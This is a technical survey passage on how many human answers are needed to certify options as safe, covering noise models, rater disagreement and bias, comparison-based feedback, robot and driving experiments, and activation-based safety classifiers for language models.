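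These results are experimental and don't bound the number of demonstrations needed. The algorithm refits the kernel's settings to the data after each round, which would invalidate the usual intervals. It accepts a start or goal if the model gives it at least a 55% probability of being safe, or in some cases only 30%, far below what a safe-testing method would require. In the simulations, a program generated the demonstrations by computing optimal routes. People also take detours when nothing is in the way, and the algorithm could wrongly infer an obstacle from one.

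### Safety boundaries inside language models

Two recent methods fit a safe set to the activations of a language model, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe the safe set as a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces. A text counts as safe if its activations satisfy

φₖᵀx ≤ ξₖ for every face k,

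where x is the list of features and the learner has to find each φₖ and ξₖ. When the model's activations leave the polytope as it writes, the method pushes them back inside before the model produces the next word.

Chen and colleagues start from a 2024 method by Lindner and others that does guarantee safety. If the true constraints are linear in the features, any mixture of safe behaviours is safe, so everything inside the convex hull of the safe examples (the smallest region without dents that contains them all) is safe too. But the standard algorithm for computing the hull of N examples with d features takes on the order of N^(d/2) steps, or 10¹⁵ for 1,000 examples and ten features. Even with unlimited computing power, the hull would be of little use for activations, because the hull of 4,000 examples with 4,000 features has no volume, and a new text's activations would almost never fall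 inside it.

Chen and colleagues therefore train the faces as a classifier, on texts already labeled safe or unsafe. This method scales to large models but loses the certificate. The polytope classified 91% of test texts correctly for Llama2-7B and 84% for the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. An ordinary neural network of the same size reached 97% and 88%, so the flat faces are somewhat less accurate, but they form a boundary that people can inspect.

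Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* that far fewer faces can be enough. They first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts them into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct, two faces worked best in 12 of 14 categories of harm, such as violence or drug abuse. Accuracy in the categories tested was between 95% and 99%. The test texts came from the same collection as the training texts, and the researchers left deliberate attacks for later work.

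Both methods have experimental support, but neither includes a bound on the number of labels. They learn from a fixed set of labelled texts, so they don't choose which text to query next. Both also train the features together with the faces, so the intervals for fixed features don't apply.

Learning even a simple boundary in such a space can take many queries. Two faces in a space of 16,384 features, the size Uehara and colleagues use, have 32,768 unknown weights. Even for a single face, with unit noise, gaps of half a point and δ = 0.05, the worst case of the lower bound for linear functions is about 280,000 answers. It would be smaller if only a few features mattered and the learner knew which. Approximation error is the harder obstacle. With 16,384 features and ζ = 0.01, MELK's undecided band would be 5.2 wide on each side, on a scale from −1 to 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a ζ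 of about 0.0002 at every possible text, which 97% accuracy on a sample of texts cannot establish.

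## How many yes-or-no human answers does a guarantee need?

Most of the counts so far assume numerical scores, but raters often say only whether a clip is safe, yes or no. We can fit such answers into the theory by defining f(x) as the share of all eligible raters who would call clip x safe, and sending each query to a rater picked at random. Each answer is then "safe" with probability f(x). The threshold h becomes a cut-off for that share, such as 50%, and the gap Δ is the distance between f(x) and h.

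Yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0 have bounded noise and meet the sub-Gaussian condition with R = ½, so the earlier proofs apply. For example, with ten features and a smallest gap of five percentage points, the worst case of the linear lower bound drops from 17,000 queries to about 4,200 because the noise has a standard deviation of at most ½ instead of 1.

A share has to stay between 0 and 1, though, and a sloping straight line eventually leaves that range. In *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) keep predictions within it by passing a Gaussian process through an S-shaped curve. They wanted to map the faintest stimuli that people can perceive. In this model, the effect of a test on the remaining uncertainty depends on the answer, so a learner cannot calculate it in advance as TruVaR does. They derived formulas for how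 a "yes" or a "no" would change the probability that any other option clears the threshold. In their experiments, query rules that counted this effect over the whole space mapped the boundary more reliably than rules that considered only the tested option. The latter tended to pick points at the edges of the space. The paper does not give a bound on the number of queries.

### From a gap to a number of answers

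The earlier formula for a single option, n = 2σ² ln(1/δ)/Δ², carries over with σ = ½. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent answers between 0 and 1, gives the same count:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²).

The table uses δ = 0.05 and a cut-off of 50%. The last column uses exact coin-toss probabilities, which allow smaller numbers because Hoeffding's inequality has to cover any answer between 0 and 1, not just yes or no.

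| Raters who would call the clip safe | Gap | Answers by Hoeffding | Answers by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 10 | 3 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 38 | 17 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 150 | about 65 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 600 | about 270 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 15,000 | about 6,800 |

These counts ensure that the majority of the sample matches the majority of all raters, provided the gap is known to be that large. The gap is unknown to a learner, so it needs a lower confidence bound above 50% to certify a clip as safe. With 38 answers, Hoeffding's bound lies 20 points below the observed share, so at least 27 of the 38 raters must say "safe". If the true share is 70%, that happens only about half the time. To certify such a clip with 95% probability, the learner needs about 150 answers, or about 2,400 if the true share is 55%.

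Dividing δ among 1,000 clips raises the 38 answers per clip only to 124.

### Why the least reliable answers locate the boundary

Near the boundary, raters are almost evenly split, so one answer reveals very little about whether that clip is safe. It reveals a great deal about where the boundary is, because the share of "safe" answers changes fastest there. Suppose the share follows the curve

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − b)/5)),

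where x is the following distance in metres and b the unknown boundary. Moving the boundary by one metre changes the share at the boundary by about five points. Twenty-three metres further out, where 99% of raters say "safe", the same move changes the share by only 0.2 points. The answers there are much less noisy, but not by enough to compensate. A hundred answers at the boundary locate b with a standard deviation of about one metre, while a hundred answers at the 99% point give about five metres.

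That calculation assumes a known curve. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, assume only that the share never falls as distance grows. Their method builds on the noisy bisection described earlier and finds a position where the share crosses or comes within ε of the cut-off h. For N positions, the main term in the number of queries is

2h(1 − h) ln N / ε².

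With 1,000 positions, a 50% cut-off and ε = 0.1, this is about 345 answers, compared with ten for bisection without errors. On the curve above, a position whose share is within ten percentage points of 50% is within about two metres of the boundary, but on a flatter curve it could be much further away. Bisection that repeats each question needs about 1,800 answers by a comparable formula, but the difference is smaller in practice. In Gretta and Price's tests with a billion positions, repetition needed 2.3 times as many answers as their method.

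### How much disorder the labels may have

Classification theorists usually look for a rule that predicts the majority opinion. The error ε is the probability that the rule mispredicts a random rater's answer about a randomly drawn clip, minus the same probability for the best rule. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) sets out the standard assumptions about noise.

Under bounded noise, at most a share β of raters, with β below one half, give the minority answer on any clip. Tsybakov noise allows near-ties but requires them to be rare. The proportion of clips where the share of yes answers is within γ of 50% is at most a constant times γ^(α/(1−α)). If that share changes at a steady rate across the boundary and clips are spread evenly, α = ½. Adversarial (or agnostic) noise limits only the error rate of the best available rule. Wrong answers may fall on any clips,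 and the majority answers need not match any available rule.

The table shows how the number of queries grows for a single dividing point on a line, with constants set to 1 and extra logarithmic factors left out. The last row applies when even the best rule mispredicts a substantial share of answers.

| Noise | Growth | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | log₂(1/ε) | 7 | 10 |
| Bounded, β = 0.3 | log₂(1/ε)/(1 − 2β)² | 42 | 62 |
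| Tsybakov, α = ½ | (1/ε)^(2−2α) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Adversarial | 1/ε² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

A simple case explains the last row. In *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) consider a single clip that either 50% + ε or 50% − ε of raters call safe. With only one clip to ask about, an active learner has no advantage, and finding the majority takes on the order of 1/ε² answers. They also cite a result that the same order of answers can be needed even without noise, if the true boundary is not among the rules the learner considers.

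With several features, the savings in labels are less certain, even under mild noise. Hanneke and Yang measure the difficulty by the star number. This is the size of the largest set of clips for which some base rule has a separate rival for each clip, one that disagrees with it on that clip and no other clip in the set. The star number is 2 for a dividing point on a line but infinite for linear boundaries with two or more features. Even without noise, the worst case for such boundaries therefore needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels, as in the search for a narrow unsafe pocket. That worst case depends on an awkward spread of clips. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) proves that for clips spread like a bell curve, among other well-behaved distributions, the number of labels again grows only like log(1/ε) under bounded noise, compared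 with 1/ε for random sampling.

A learner that may abstain can avoid many of the extra answers that near-ties require. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy assign each abstention a loss of ½ − p, slightly less than the average loss from guessing. In the one-clip example, the learner abstains and needs no answers. For a dividing point on a line, the number of answers grows like log²(1/ε)/p², whatever the noise. If the loss for abstaining is 0.49, p is 0.01 and 1/p² is 10,000, so the method has no advantage at ε = 0.01 and helps only when ε is much smaller. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) gives the first such algorithm that also runs in reasonable computing time. For safety, a team can treat every abstention as "unsafe", which rules out some useful options but avoids certifying anything as safe on weak evidence.

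Raters can also abstain. The algorithm in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) can locate the boundary from "can't tell" answers alone if these become steadily more common towards the boundary. If their frequency levels off near the boundary, the algorithm has to rely on the noisy labels.

In all these results, ε is an average over clips. A rule with an error of 0.001 may still be wrong about every clip of a rare and dangerous kind, so a small ε is a weaker guarantee than a certificate for each option.

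### Where raters differ from coins

Hoeffding's inequality requires the answers to be independent. Answers from one person usually aren't, because a strict rater tends to be strict about many clips. Suppose 12 raters give 50 answers each, and any two answers from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1. For estimating how often raters say "safe" overall, the 600 answers are only as informative as 600/(1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 102 independent ones. If 200 raters give three answers each, with the same correlation, the 600 answers are as informative as 500 independent ones.

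Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring who gave each rating. They used 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had rated for safety, and simulated comparisons between a model that matched the raters and a slightly worse one. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when they drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept track of who had rated what. On a set of social media comments, where the same people rated batches of 20, keeping track raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on several measures.

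Recruiting more people helps less if all of them share an influence, such as the same training session. The variance of the average of N answers is then

f(1 − f)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N,

where ρ is the correlation between any two answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this formula for votes among AI agents. As N grows, the variance levels off at f(1 − f)ρ instead of shrinking to zero. *Odds Law* (2026) restates the result as an effective number of votes, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.02, matching the precision of 38 independent answers takes 156 answers. Matching that of 600 is impossible, because the ceiling is 50.

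Replacing people with language models can make the problem of correlated errors worse. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.36 between the errors of 21 model judges that checked product labels, so the 21 judges together were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

Raters' standards also drift. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that when threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. Warning people about the effect and paying them to resist it did not remove it. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in visual search, by contrast, observers miss more targets when targets are rare. Judging a clip involves both spotting a hazard and deciding whether it counts as unsafe, so it is hard to predict which way raters will drift.

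Active learning can make drift in an annotator's answers harder to detect, because the learner asks about different regions at different times as it closes in on the boundary. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which studies irritating phrases, not safety, shows how a fixed set of items can limit the damage. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. The items came in random order, so the rise affected all categories about equally. If a learner had asked about short distances on the first day and long ones on the second, the same rise would have looked like an effect of distance. A drift of 4.4 points is also nearly as large as the 5-point gap between 50% and a clip at 55%.

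One precaution is to mix a fixed set of reference clips into every batch. Another is to ask which of two clips is safer, since people are poor at absolute judgments, according to the literature reviewed in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026). But comparisons alone only rank the clips and cannot show where in the ranking "unsafe" begins.

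### How 1,000 answers can certify the wrong set

Averaging removes independent errors but not errors that raters share. Suppose ten clips show following distances of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 metres. If people were sitting in the car, 90% would call a distance of 40 metres or more safe, and 10% would call a shorter distance safe. But the video makes every gap look ten metres longer, so the 35-metre clip looks like 45 metres and 90% of raters call it safe instead of 10%.

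With ten answers per clip and δ = 0.05 divided among the ten clips, Hoeffding's lower bound lies 51 percentage points below the observed share, so the learner certifies nothing. With 100 answers per clip, or 1,000 in total, the bound lies 16 points below. The learner then almost certainly certifies every clip from 35 metres up, including one that 90% of people in the car would call unsafe, an error it avoided with ten answers per clip.

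*Odds Law* proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority vote approaches the chance of meeting a situation that misleads most voters.

Shared bias acts like the approximation error ζ of imperfect features. If it can reach five points in either direction, no number of answers can show whether a clip within five points of the cut-off is above or below it, even when raters judge each clip separately. MELK's undecided band is several times wider than ζ, and with two features it would cover every possible share.

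### What current disagreement implies

Recent measurements of agreement make it possible to put realistic numbers into the formula. If a share f of raters calls an item safe, two random raters agree about it with probability A = f² + (1 − f)². Then Δ² = (2A − 1)/4 for a 50% cut-off, and Hoeffding's count becomes

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (2A − 1).

Three of the measurements concern AI agents. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two raters used safety criteria written for each case and disagreed on only 6 of 216 runs. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three raters were unanimous on 70 of 84 agent actions, and in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of raters agreed on 128 of 160 runs. The other two measurements come from *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), where two radiologists labelled possible answers to clinical questions. The answer counts use δ = 0.05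 and assume that raters are equally likely to disagree on every item.

| Labels | Pairwise agreement | Implied majority | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LPS-Bench* | 97.2% | 99% | 7 |
| *AURA-Eval* | 88.9% | 94% | 8 |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | 80.0% | 89% | 10 |
| Clinical answers, "unsafe" | 79.4% | 88% | 11 |
| Clinical answers, "high-risk" | 59.8% | 72% | 31 |

The assumption behind these seemingly manageable counts is doubtful. An agreement of 80% could mean that every item splits raters 89 to 11, or that raters are unanimous on 60% of items and evenly split on the rest. In the second case, no number of answers would settle the remaining 40%. Two or three raters per item are not enough to distinguish these cases, because the chance that they all agree depends only on the average of f(1 − f), which is the same in both. Distinguishing them takes at least four raters per item, while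 Pandita and colleagues describe three to five as standard practice.

Datasets with many raters suggest that raters disagree mostly on certain items. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts and found that ratings varied most for prompts of medium to fairly high harm, which are the ones an active learner would choose. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.55 on 225 prompts drawn mainly from a safety filter's mistakes. If safe and harmful labels were equally common, this would imply 11 answers for a typical prompt, but that figure is again based on an average, and a clip on which only 55% of people agree still needs 600.

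Even unusually large datasets leave many items undecided. *SimBench* (2025) describes 990 chatbot conversations with about 72 answers per question. That many answers can certify an item as safe at the 5% level if at least 65% of raters call it safe. Keeping the chance of any false certificate among all 990 to at most 5% would require about 76%.

### Is majority opinion the right standard?

A 50% cut-off certifies clips that almost half of all raters consider unsafe. Majority voting makes sense if each item has a true label and raters make honest, independent mistakes about it. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, work out how much noise majority voting can tolerate under those conditions and still recover the label optimally. But the minority may have noticed a danger that the others missed. If only one rater in ten sees a child between two parked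 cars, the other 90% may rate the clip safe, and it passes easily.

The two possible mistakes may also not be equally bad. Suppose approving an unsafe clip is 19 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, and the share of "safe" answers is a fair estimate of the probability that the clip is safe. Approval is then worthwhile only if that share is above 19/20, or 95%. Lindner and colleagues use the same figure in a milder example, a low-calorie biscuit that at least 95% of customers should like. A strict cut-off also gives some protection against shared bias, because the bias has to shift many more opinions than it would under a looser cut-off before an obviously unsafe clip passes.

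A stricter cut-off requires more answers. Five unanimous raters are enough to certify a clip at a 50% cut-off, because if at most half of people would call it safe, the chance that all five raters do is at most 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%. A 95% cut-off takes 59 unanimous raters, and a clip that 99% of people call safe would pass that test only 55% of the time. Asking 181 raters and allowing up to four "unsafe" answers raises that clip's chance of passing to 96%, while still limiting the chance of a false certificate to 5%. Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice here because it would require 600 unanimous answers instead of 59.

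Careless answers limit how strict the cut-off can be. If raters press the wrong key 5% of the time, a clip that everyone considers safe gets a 95% share of "safe" answers. The gap between that share and a 95% cut-off is zero, so no number of answers can certify the clip. In the study of irritating phrases, annotators changed their label on 16% and 24% of hidden repeats. A team that wants a 95% cut-off would therefore have to measure the error rate first and correct for it, or ask each rater more than once.

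Whether a clip passes a cut-off also depends on who the raters are. If 90% of one group and 30% of another call a clip safe, an evenly mixed panel gives 60%, which passes a 50% cut-off, but a panel with three times as many people from the second group gives 45%, which fails. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) collected harm ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images from 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. A random Black rater gave a higher harm score than a random White rater with probability 0.57, and a random woman gave a higher score than a random man with probability 0.55. These average differences are modest, and PluriHarms also found that raters' traits explained only a few per cent of the variation in scores, but averages can hide large differences on particular items.

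Asking experts does not necessarily settle such disputes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that board-certified psychiatrists could not reliably agree on chatbot responses about mental health, and attributed this to their different professional frameworks.

An alternative is to require a "safe" majority in every group. An image is then falsely certified only if the test errs on a group whose majority says "unsafe", so each group can use the full δ of 0.05. But each group needs its own answers. With 30 groups and 70% of each answering "safe", Hoeffding's bound requires 30 × 38 = 1,140 answers per image, compared with the roughly 32 that Rastogi and colleagues collected.

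## What have experiments with human judges shown?

People often find it easier to compare two options than to score one, so in several experiments human judges choose the better of two clips, walking patterns or controller settings. These comparisons work well for finding the best option, but they only rank the options.

### Why comparisons alone do not locate the threshold

In the usual model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers option x to option x′ with probability

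1 / (1 + exp(−(f(x) − f(x′)))).

The probability of each comparison's outcome depends only on the difference between the two clips' safety values. Suppose three clips have safety values of 3, 4 and 6. Adding 3 to each gives 6, 7 and 9 and leaves every probability unchanged. But if the safety threshold is 5, only one clip is safe with the original values, and all three are safe with the new ones. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. A Gaussian process fitted to comparisons still gives a value for every clip, but the overall level of those values comes from the average that the user assumed beforehand.

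The missing level doesn't matter if the aim is only to find the best option. In *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) prove that comparisons can find a near-best option with about as many queries as numerical scores, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes a known kernel and a valid norm bound B. When one option is much better than the other, the answer is almost always the same and reveals little about the size of the difference. An earlier bound therefore contained the square of a factor that can exceed 22,000 for values between −5 and 5. Kayal and colleagues remove this factor from the bound by working in rounds and dropping options that are unlikely to be the best, so later comparisons are between options of similar value.

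The algorithm was tested on artificial functions and on Yelp reviews of 275 restaurants, each described by 32 numbers, with the star ratings of 20 users used in place of live answers. It chose better options on average than an earlier method. Its guarantee doesn't cover safety, so if every option were dangerous, it would find the least dangerous one.

A reference option can supply the missing level. If a clip is known to score exactly 5, the threshold, judges can be asked whether another clip is safer than it, and the cut-off is 50% "yes" answers. Letham and colleagues point out that finding every option people prefer to a baseline is a level set problem of this kind. If the reference scores 6 instead, the cut-off falls to 27%, because under the Bradley–Terry model that is how often a clip at the threshold would win the comparison. If the team knows only that the reference is safe, any clip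 safer than the reference is also safe, but comparisons can't show whether the others are.

Ordered labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" also supply a level. A typical model gives the probability of the lowest label as

1 / (1 + exp(−(b − f(x))/c)),

where b is the boundary between the lowest label and the next, and c measures how noisy the labels are. Adding 3 to f now changes the answers, unless b also rises by 3, in which case the set of options above b stays the same.

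### Exoskeletons and a four-legged robot

*ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) combined labels with comparisons. Three people without disabilities each completed 40 trials in a motorised exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs. The 1,750 possible gaits varied in step length, step duration and two pelvis angles. After each trial, the user labelled the gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good", and could compare it with the previous one. "Very bad" meant that the user felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat the gait.

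Li and colleagues expected the labels to be noisier than the comparisons, because people have to remember all the earlier gaits to label consistently. But only the labels could show which gaits to avoid.

Their algorithm, ROIAL, estimated how much each user liked every gait outside the "very bad" region. It tested a gait only if

μ(x) + 0.45σ(x) > b,

with b fixed in advance. Among these gaits, it picked the one whose answers it expected to be most informative. The plus sign makes the rule optimistic, whereas SafeOpt's is pessimistic. By the model's own estimate, a gait with a 67% chance of being very bad could still qualify. The researchers considered an occasional bad gait tolerable, and they proved no limit on violations or queries.

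The last ten trials checked the model's predictions, and most predicted labels were within one category of the user's label. This is weak evidence, because a program that always predicted "neutral" would also be within one category unless the user answered "very bad". To spare the users, the check left out gaits that the model predicted to be very bad, so it couldn't show whether the algorithm was right to avoid them.

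The results were more informative about individual taste. All three users strongly disliked gaits with the smallest pelvis angles but disagreed about step length and duration. A search for each person's favourite gait would have collected little data on the gaits they disliked.

A year later, an overlapping team adapted this rule for a four-legged robot. *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) used two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", and asked the user to compare performance. The learner tuned four settings of a controller that steers the robot around obstacles, choosing from about 13,000 combinations. One user's feedback guided 90 runs in simulation, 21 in a laboratory and nine outdoors. There were some minor safety violations during the search, but with the final settings the robot passed between the obstacles.

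This version subtracted half a standard deviation instead of adding 0.45, so a combination needed at least a 69% chance of being safe by the model's estimate. Subtracting two standard deviations would require 98%. Cosner and colleagues say that their method avoids unsafe options but doesn't guarantee that it never tests one.

The controller's own safety theorem requires two of the settings to be large enough to cover the worst errors in the robot's perception. When the researchers used their estimates of these worst-case values, the robot stayed safe but made no progress towards its goal. One estimate was 0.485, but the search allowed at most 0.05 for that setting, so by that estimate no combination in the search satisfied the theorem. The final choice rested on the user's judgement.

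The method also uses one function for both safety and performance, which ranks every safe combination above every unsafe one. If the user prefers a fast, risky run to a slow, safe one, that comparison contradicts the labels. StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues used in their spinal cord treatment, avoids this conflict because comparisons affect only the reward, so their safety theorem doesn't depend on them. Their theorem about the final choice assumes numerical rewards, so it doesn't cover the version they used on the patient.

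### A perception test with 1,000 answers

Some perception experiments find a threshold without asking people to judge where it lies. Letham and colleagues showed one of the paper's authors 1,000 striped patterns and asked whether the scrambled half was on the left or the right. Guessing gives 50% correct answers, and the researchers aimed to map where the share reaches 75%. Because they knew the right answers, this threshold didn't depend on the viewer's idea of what counts as visible. Safety ratings can't be scored this way because they have no known right answers.

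The researchers selected the patterns in advance, spreading them evenly over the possible combinations of eight properties. They fitted a six-dimensional model to the answers and used it to simulate new answers for comparing query rules, with 280 runs for each rule. Rules based on the whole space did better than an even spread that ignored earlier answers, but the straddle rule and the rules based only on the tested pattern did not. The results are based on one person's vision, and that person never judged a pattern selected by a query rule.

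At the 75% threshold, a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.43, almost as large as the function's full range (0.5 to 1). With so much noise, one of the rules that considered only the tested pattern placed 99% of its queries near an edge of the space in an artificial six-dimensional test, compared with 47% for an even spread. In a two-dimensional test, every rule designed for thresholds beat the even spread. A team with six or more features should therefore compare an algorithm with an even or random spread before paying raters to answer its queries.

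### Reporting crashes

A person who compares settings on a real machine can also report a crash, which can be any behaviour they reject outright. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, introduce CrashPBO, which treats each reported crash as worse than every successful trial. Twelve successes and three crashes therefore produce 36 comparisons without extra questions.

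The first tests of the method used artificial functions with one to eight dimensions, where about half of all options led to a crash. When people can remember or replay the best trial so far, each new option can be compared with it. In simulations of this case, using crash reports cut the share of trials that crashed from 30% to 11%. When both options in each comparison were new, the share fell only from 18% to 12%.

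SafeOpt with a guessed multiplier of 2 rarely crashed when its model was correct, but it found no better options than random search did. On standard test functions that didn't match its model, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO.

Three people then used CrashPBO to tune two timing settings for a quadcopter's backflip, with 15 trials each. One ended up with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip. Each had two or three crashes. Trials took a median of 25 seconds without a crash and 75 seconds with one, so a session with three crashes would take about nine minutes.

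In a second test, a person tuned three settings of a controller that swings a pendulum upright. The swing failed in four of 20 trials with CrashPBO, eight with comparisons alone and nine with random settings. With a weight added to the pendulum, it failed six, eight and twelve times, respectively. Each count comes from a single run. If the trials were independent and the methods equally good, a difference at least as large as four failures versus eight would occur about 30% of the time. A third test involved tuning four settings of a self-balancing robot in two tasks of 20 trials each. The robot crashed four times in one task and three times in the other.

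Menn and colleagues state that CrashPBO does not guarantee safety. Its model also has no threshold, because it converts crash reports into comparisons, and adding a constant to f changes none of them. A single mistaken report can also introduce many errors. For example, a false crash report after 12 successes adds 12 false comparisons.

### What an hour of answers achieves

The number of queries is a poor measure of a judge's effort when some questions take much longer to answer than others. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) measured how long people took to answer each question about a car-racing game where driving onto the grass or kerb counts as unsafe. They trained a model of the game on 600 recorded episodes. A person drove in this model for five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on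 purpose, and then answered questions about moments or very short clips from those drives. The researchers used the answers to train a reward function, which a planner then used to drive the car in the original game.

The table shows how much feedback each format needed to produce its best driver. The first row is the method of Reddy and colleagues.

| Format | Seconds per answer | Answers | Minutes |
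|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for single moments, computer-generated clips | 1.7 | 3,675 | 102 |
| Labels for single moments, clips from the person's driving | 1.7 | 2,205 | 61 |
| Comparisons | 7.1 | 500 | 59 |
| Comparisons that allow "equal" | 7.4 | 500 | 62 |
| Safety questions, then a comparison | 7.9 | 500 | 66 |

From 20 minutes onwards, comparisons produced better driving than labels on the same kind of clip for the same amount of the person's time. Counting queries overstates this advantage, because it makes comparisons look more than four times as efficient even though both methods took about an hour.

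This is surprising, because a label with three choices can carry up to 1.6 bits of information in 1.7 seconds, while a plain comparison carries at most one bit in seven seconds. A likely reason is that successive labels repeat each other, since the 2,205 labels described moments from only 45 clips.

With the first method, the person also had to wait about four hours in total while the computer generated clips. None of the totals includes the time to record the 600 episodes, which would be another five hours if each took 30 seconds, like the episodes in the learned simulator. The answer times may not carry over to other tasks, because the clips being compared covered only about 0.6 seconds of driving. With five-second clips, a rater would spend ten seconds watching each pair before answering.

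Plain comparisons had no obvious effect on safety compared with labels. The combined format did better. The person first said whether each clip was safe, and compared the two clips only if both were. This took about half a second longer per query than comparisons that allowed "equal". With 500 queries, the car spent significantly less time on the grass over ten test drives than with either kind of comparison alone. It slowed down more for bends, and scored significantly lower for progress along the track than with comparisons that allowed "equal".

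The improvement came from giving safety answers more weight in training. If only one clip was safe, the training target was a 100% preference for it. If both were safe and the person preferred one, the target was only 75%. When the model predicts a 50% preference for each clip, the training gradient from a safety answer is therefore twice as large as that from an ordinary preference. Kazantzidis and colleagues prove that this weighting gives safety priority, but their theorem doesn't bound violations or the number of queries.

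The safety answers indicate whether each clip is safe, but training uses only the comparison within each pair. Two unsafe clips get the same 50% target as two equally good safe clips, so adding a constant to the reward has no effect on training. The learned reward function ranks safe driving above unsafe driving but doesn't mark the boundary between them. A separate model fitted to the safety answers could estimate that boundary, and 500 pairs would provide up to 1,000 answers.

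Adding hazards took more of the person's time. When the researchers added potholes to the road, they used 1,000 queries at 8.7 seconds each, or about 140 minutes. When they also added other cars, they used 1,500 queries at 9.1 seconds each, or nearly four hours. With all three hazards present, giving them priority over ordinary preferences no longer improved safety for every hazard. The car hit other vehicles less often but drove onto grass and into potholes more often.

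Wrong safety answers reduced performance far more than wrong preferences did. The combined format still worked fairly well when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe. When they corrupted answers about pairs with at least one unsafe clip, it worked to some extent at error rates up to 10% but failed above 15%.

A second person labelled the same pairs and took about as long per query. When both people answered, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. But one or both skipped 35% of all pairs, often because the simulator's picture was faulty or the case was debatable. The debatable cases included cars driving close to the grass, which matter most for locating a boundary. The second person treated most of these as safe, and the car trained on the second person's answers drove close to the edge of the road slightly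 more often, though it never left the road in the tests.

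## Can a learned boundary be checked without trusting the model?

Model-based intervals depend on assumptions that the answers cannot confirm, such as the norm bound B. A team can avoid these assumptions by separating learning from checking. It learns the boundary, freezes the certified set, and then has raters judge a new random sample of options from that set. The boundary can come from a Gaussian process with a guessed β, a neural network or an engineer's rule of thumb, because the calculation behind the check doesn't depend on how the set was chosen.

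### What 300 random clips can show

If a share p of the certified clips is unsafe, the chance that n clips drawn at random are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%. So if all 300 clips are safe, the team can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the set is unsafe.

One or two unsafe clips in the sample raise the limit, as the table shows. All its figures are for 95% confidence.

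| Unsafe clips found | Limit from 300 clips | Clips needed for a 1% limit | Clips needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 | about 6,300 |

A set has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A sample of 300 clips has a 22% chance of containing no unsafe clips if 0.5% of the clips in the set are unsafe, and a 74% chance if 0.1% are.

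The team also has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose it checks 299 clips and accepts the set if all are safe, but if exactly one is unsafe, it checks 174 more and accepts the set if those are all safe. Each row of the table is valid on its own, but this plan accepts a set with 1% unsafe clips 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The check limits how many unsafe clips are in the set, but not how many safe clips are left out, so a set containing only the seed options would pass easily.

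### Why the learner's own queries cannot serve as the sample

Suppose 1,000 certified clips include ten unsafe ones (1%), all among the 50 clips nearest the boundary. A learner that tests only those 50 finds that 20% are unsafe, while one that tests only the other 950 finds none. The learner also uses the test results to redraw the boundary. Once it has removed every clip that raters called unsafe, the only tested clips left are those they called safe, even if some untested clips are unsafe.

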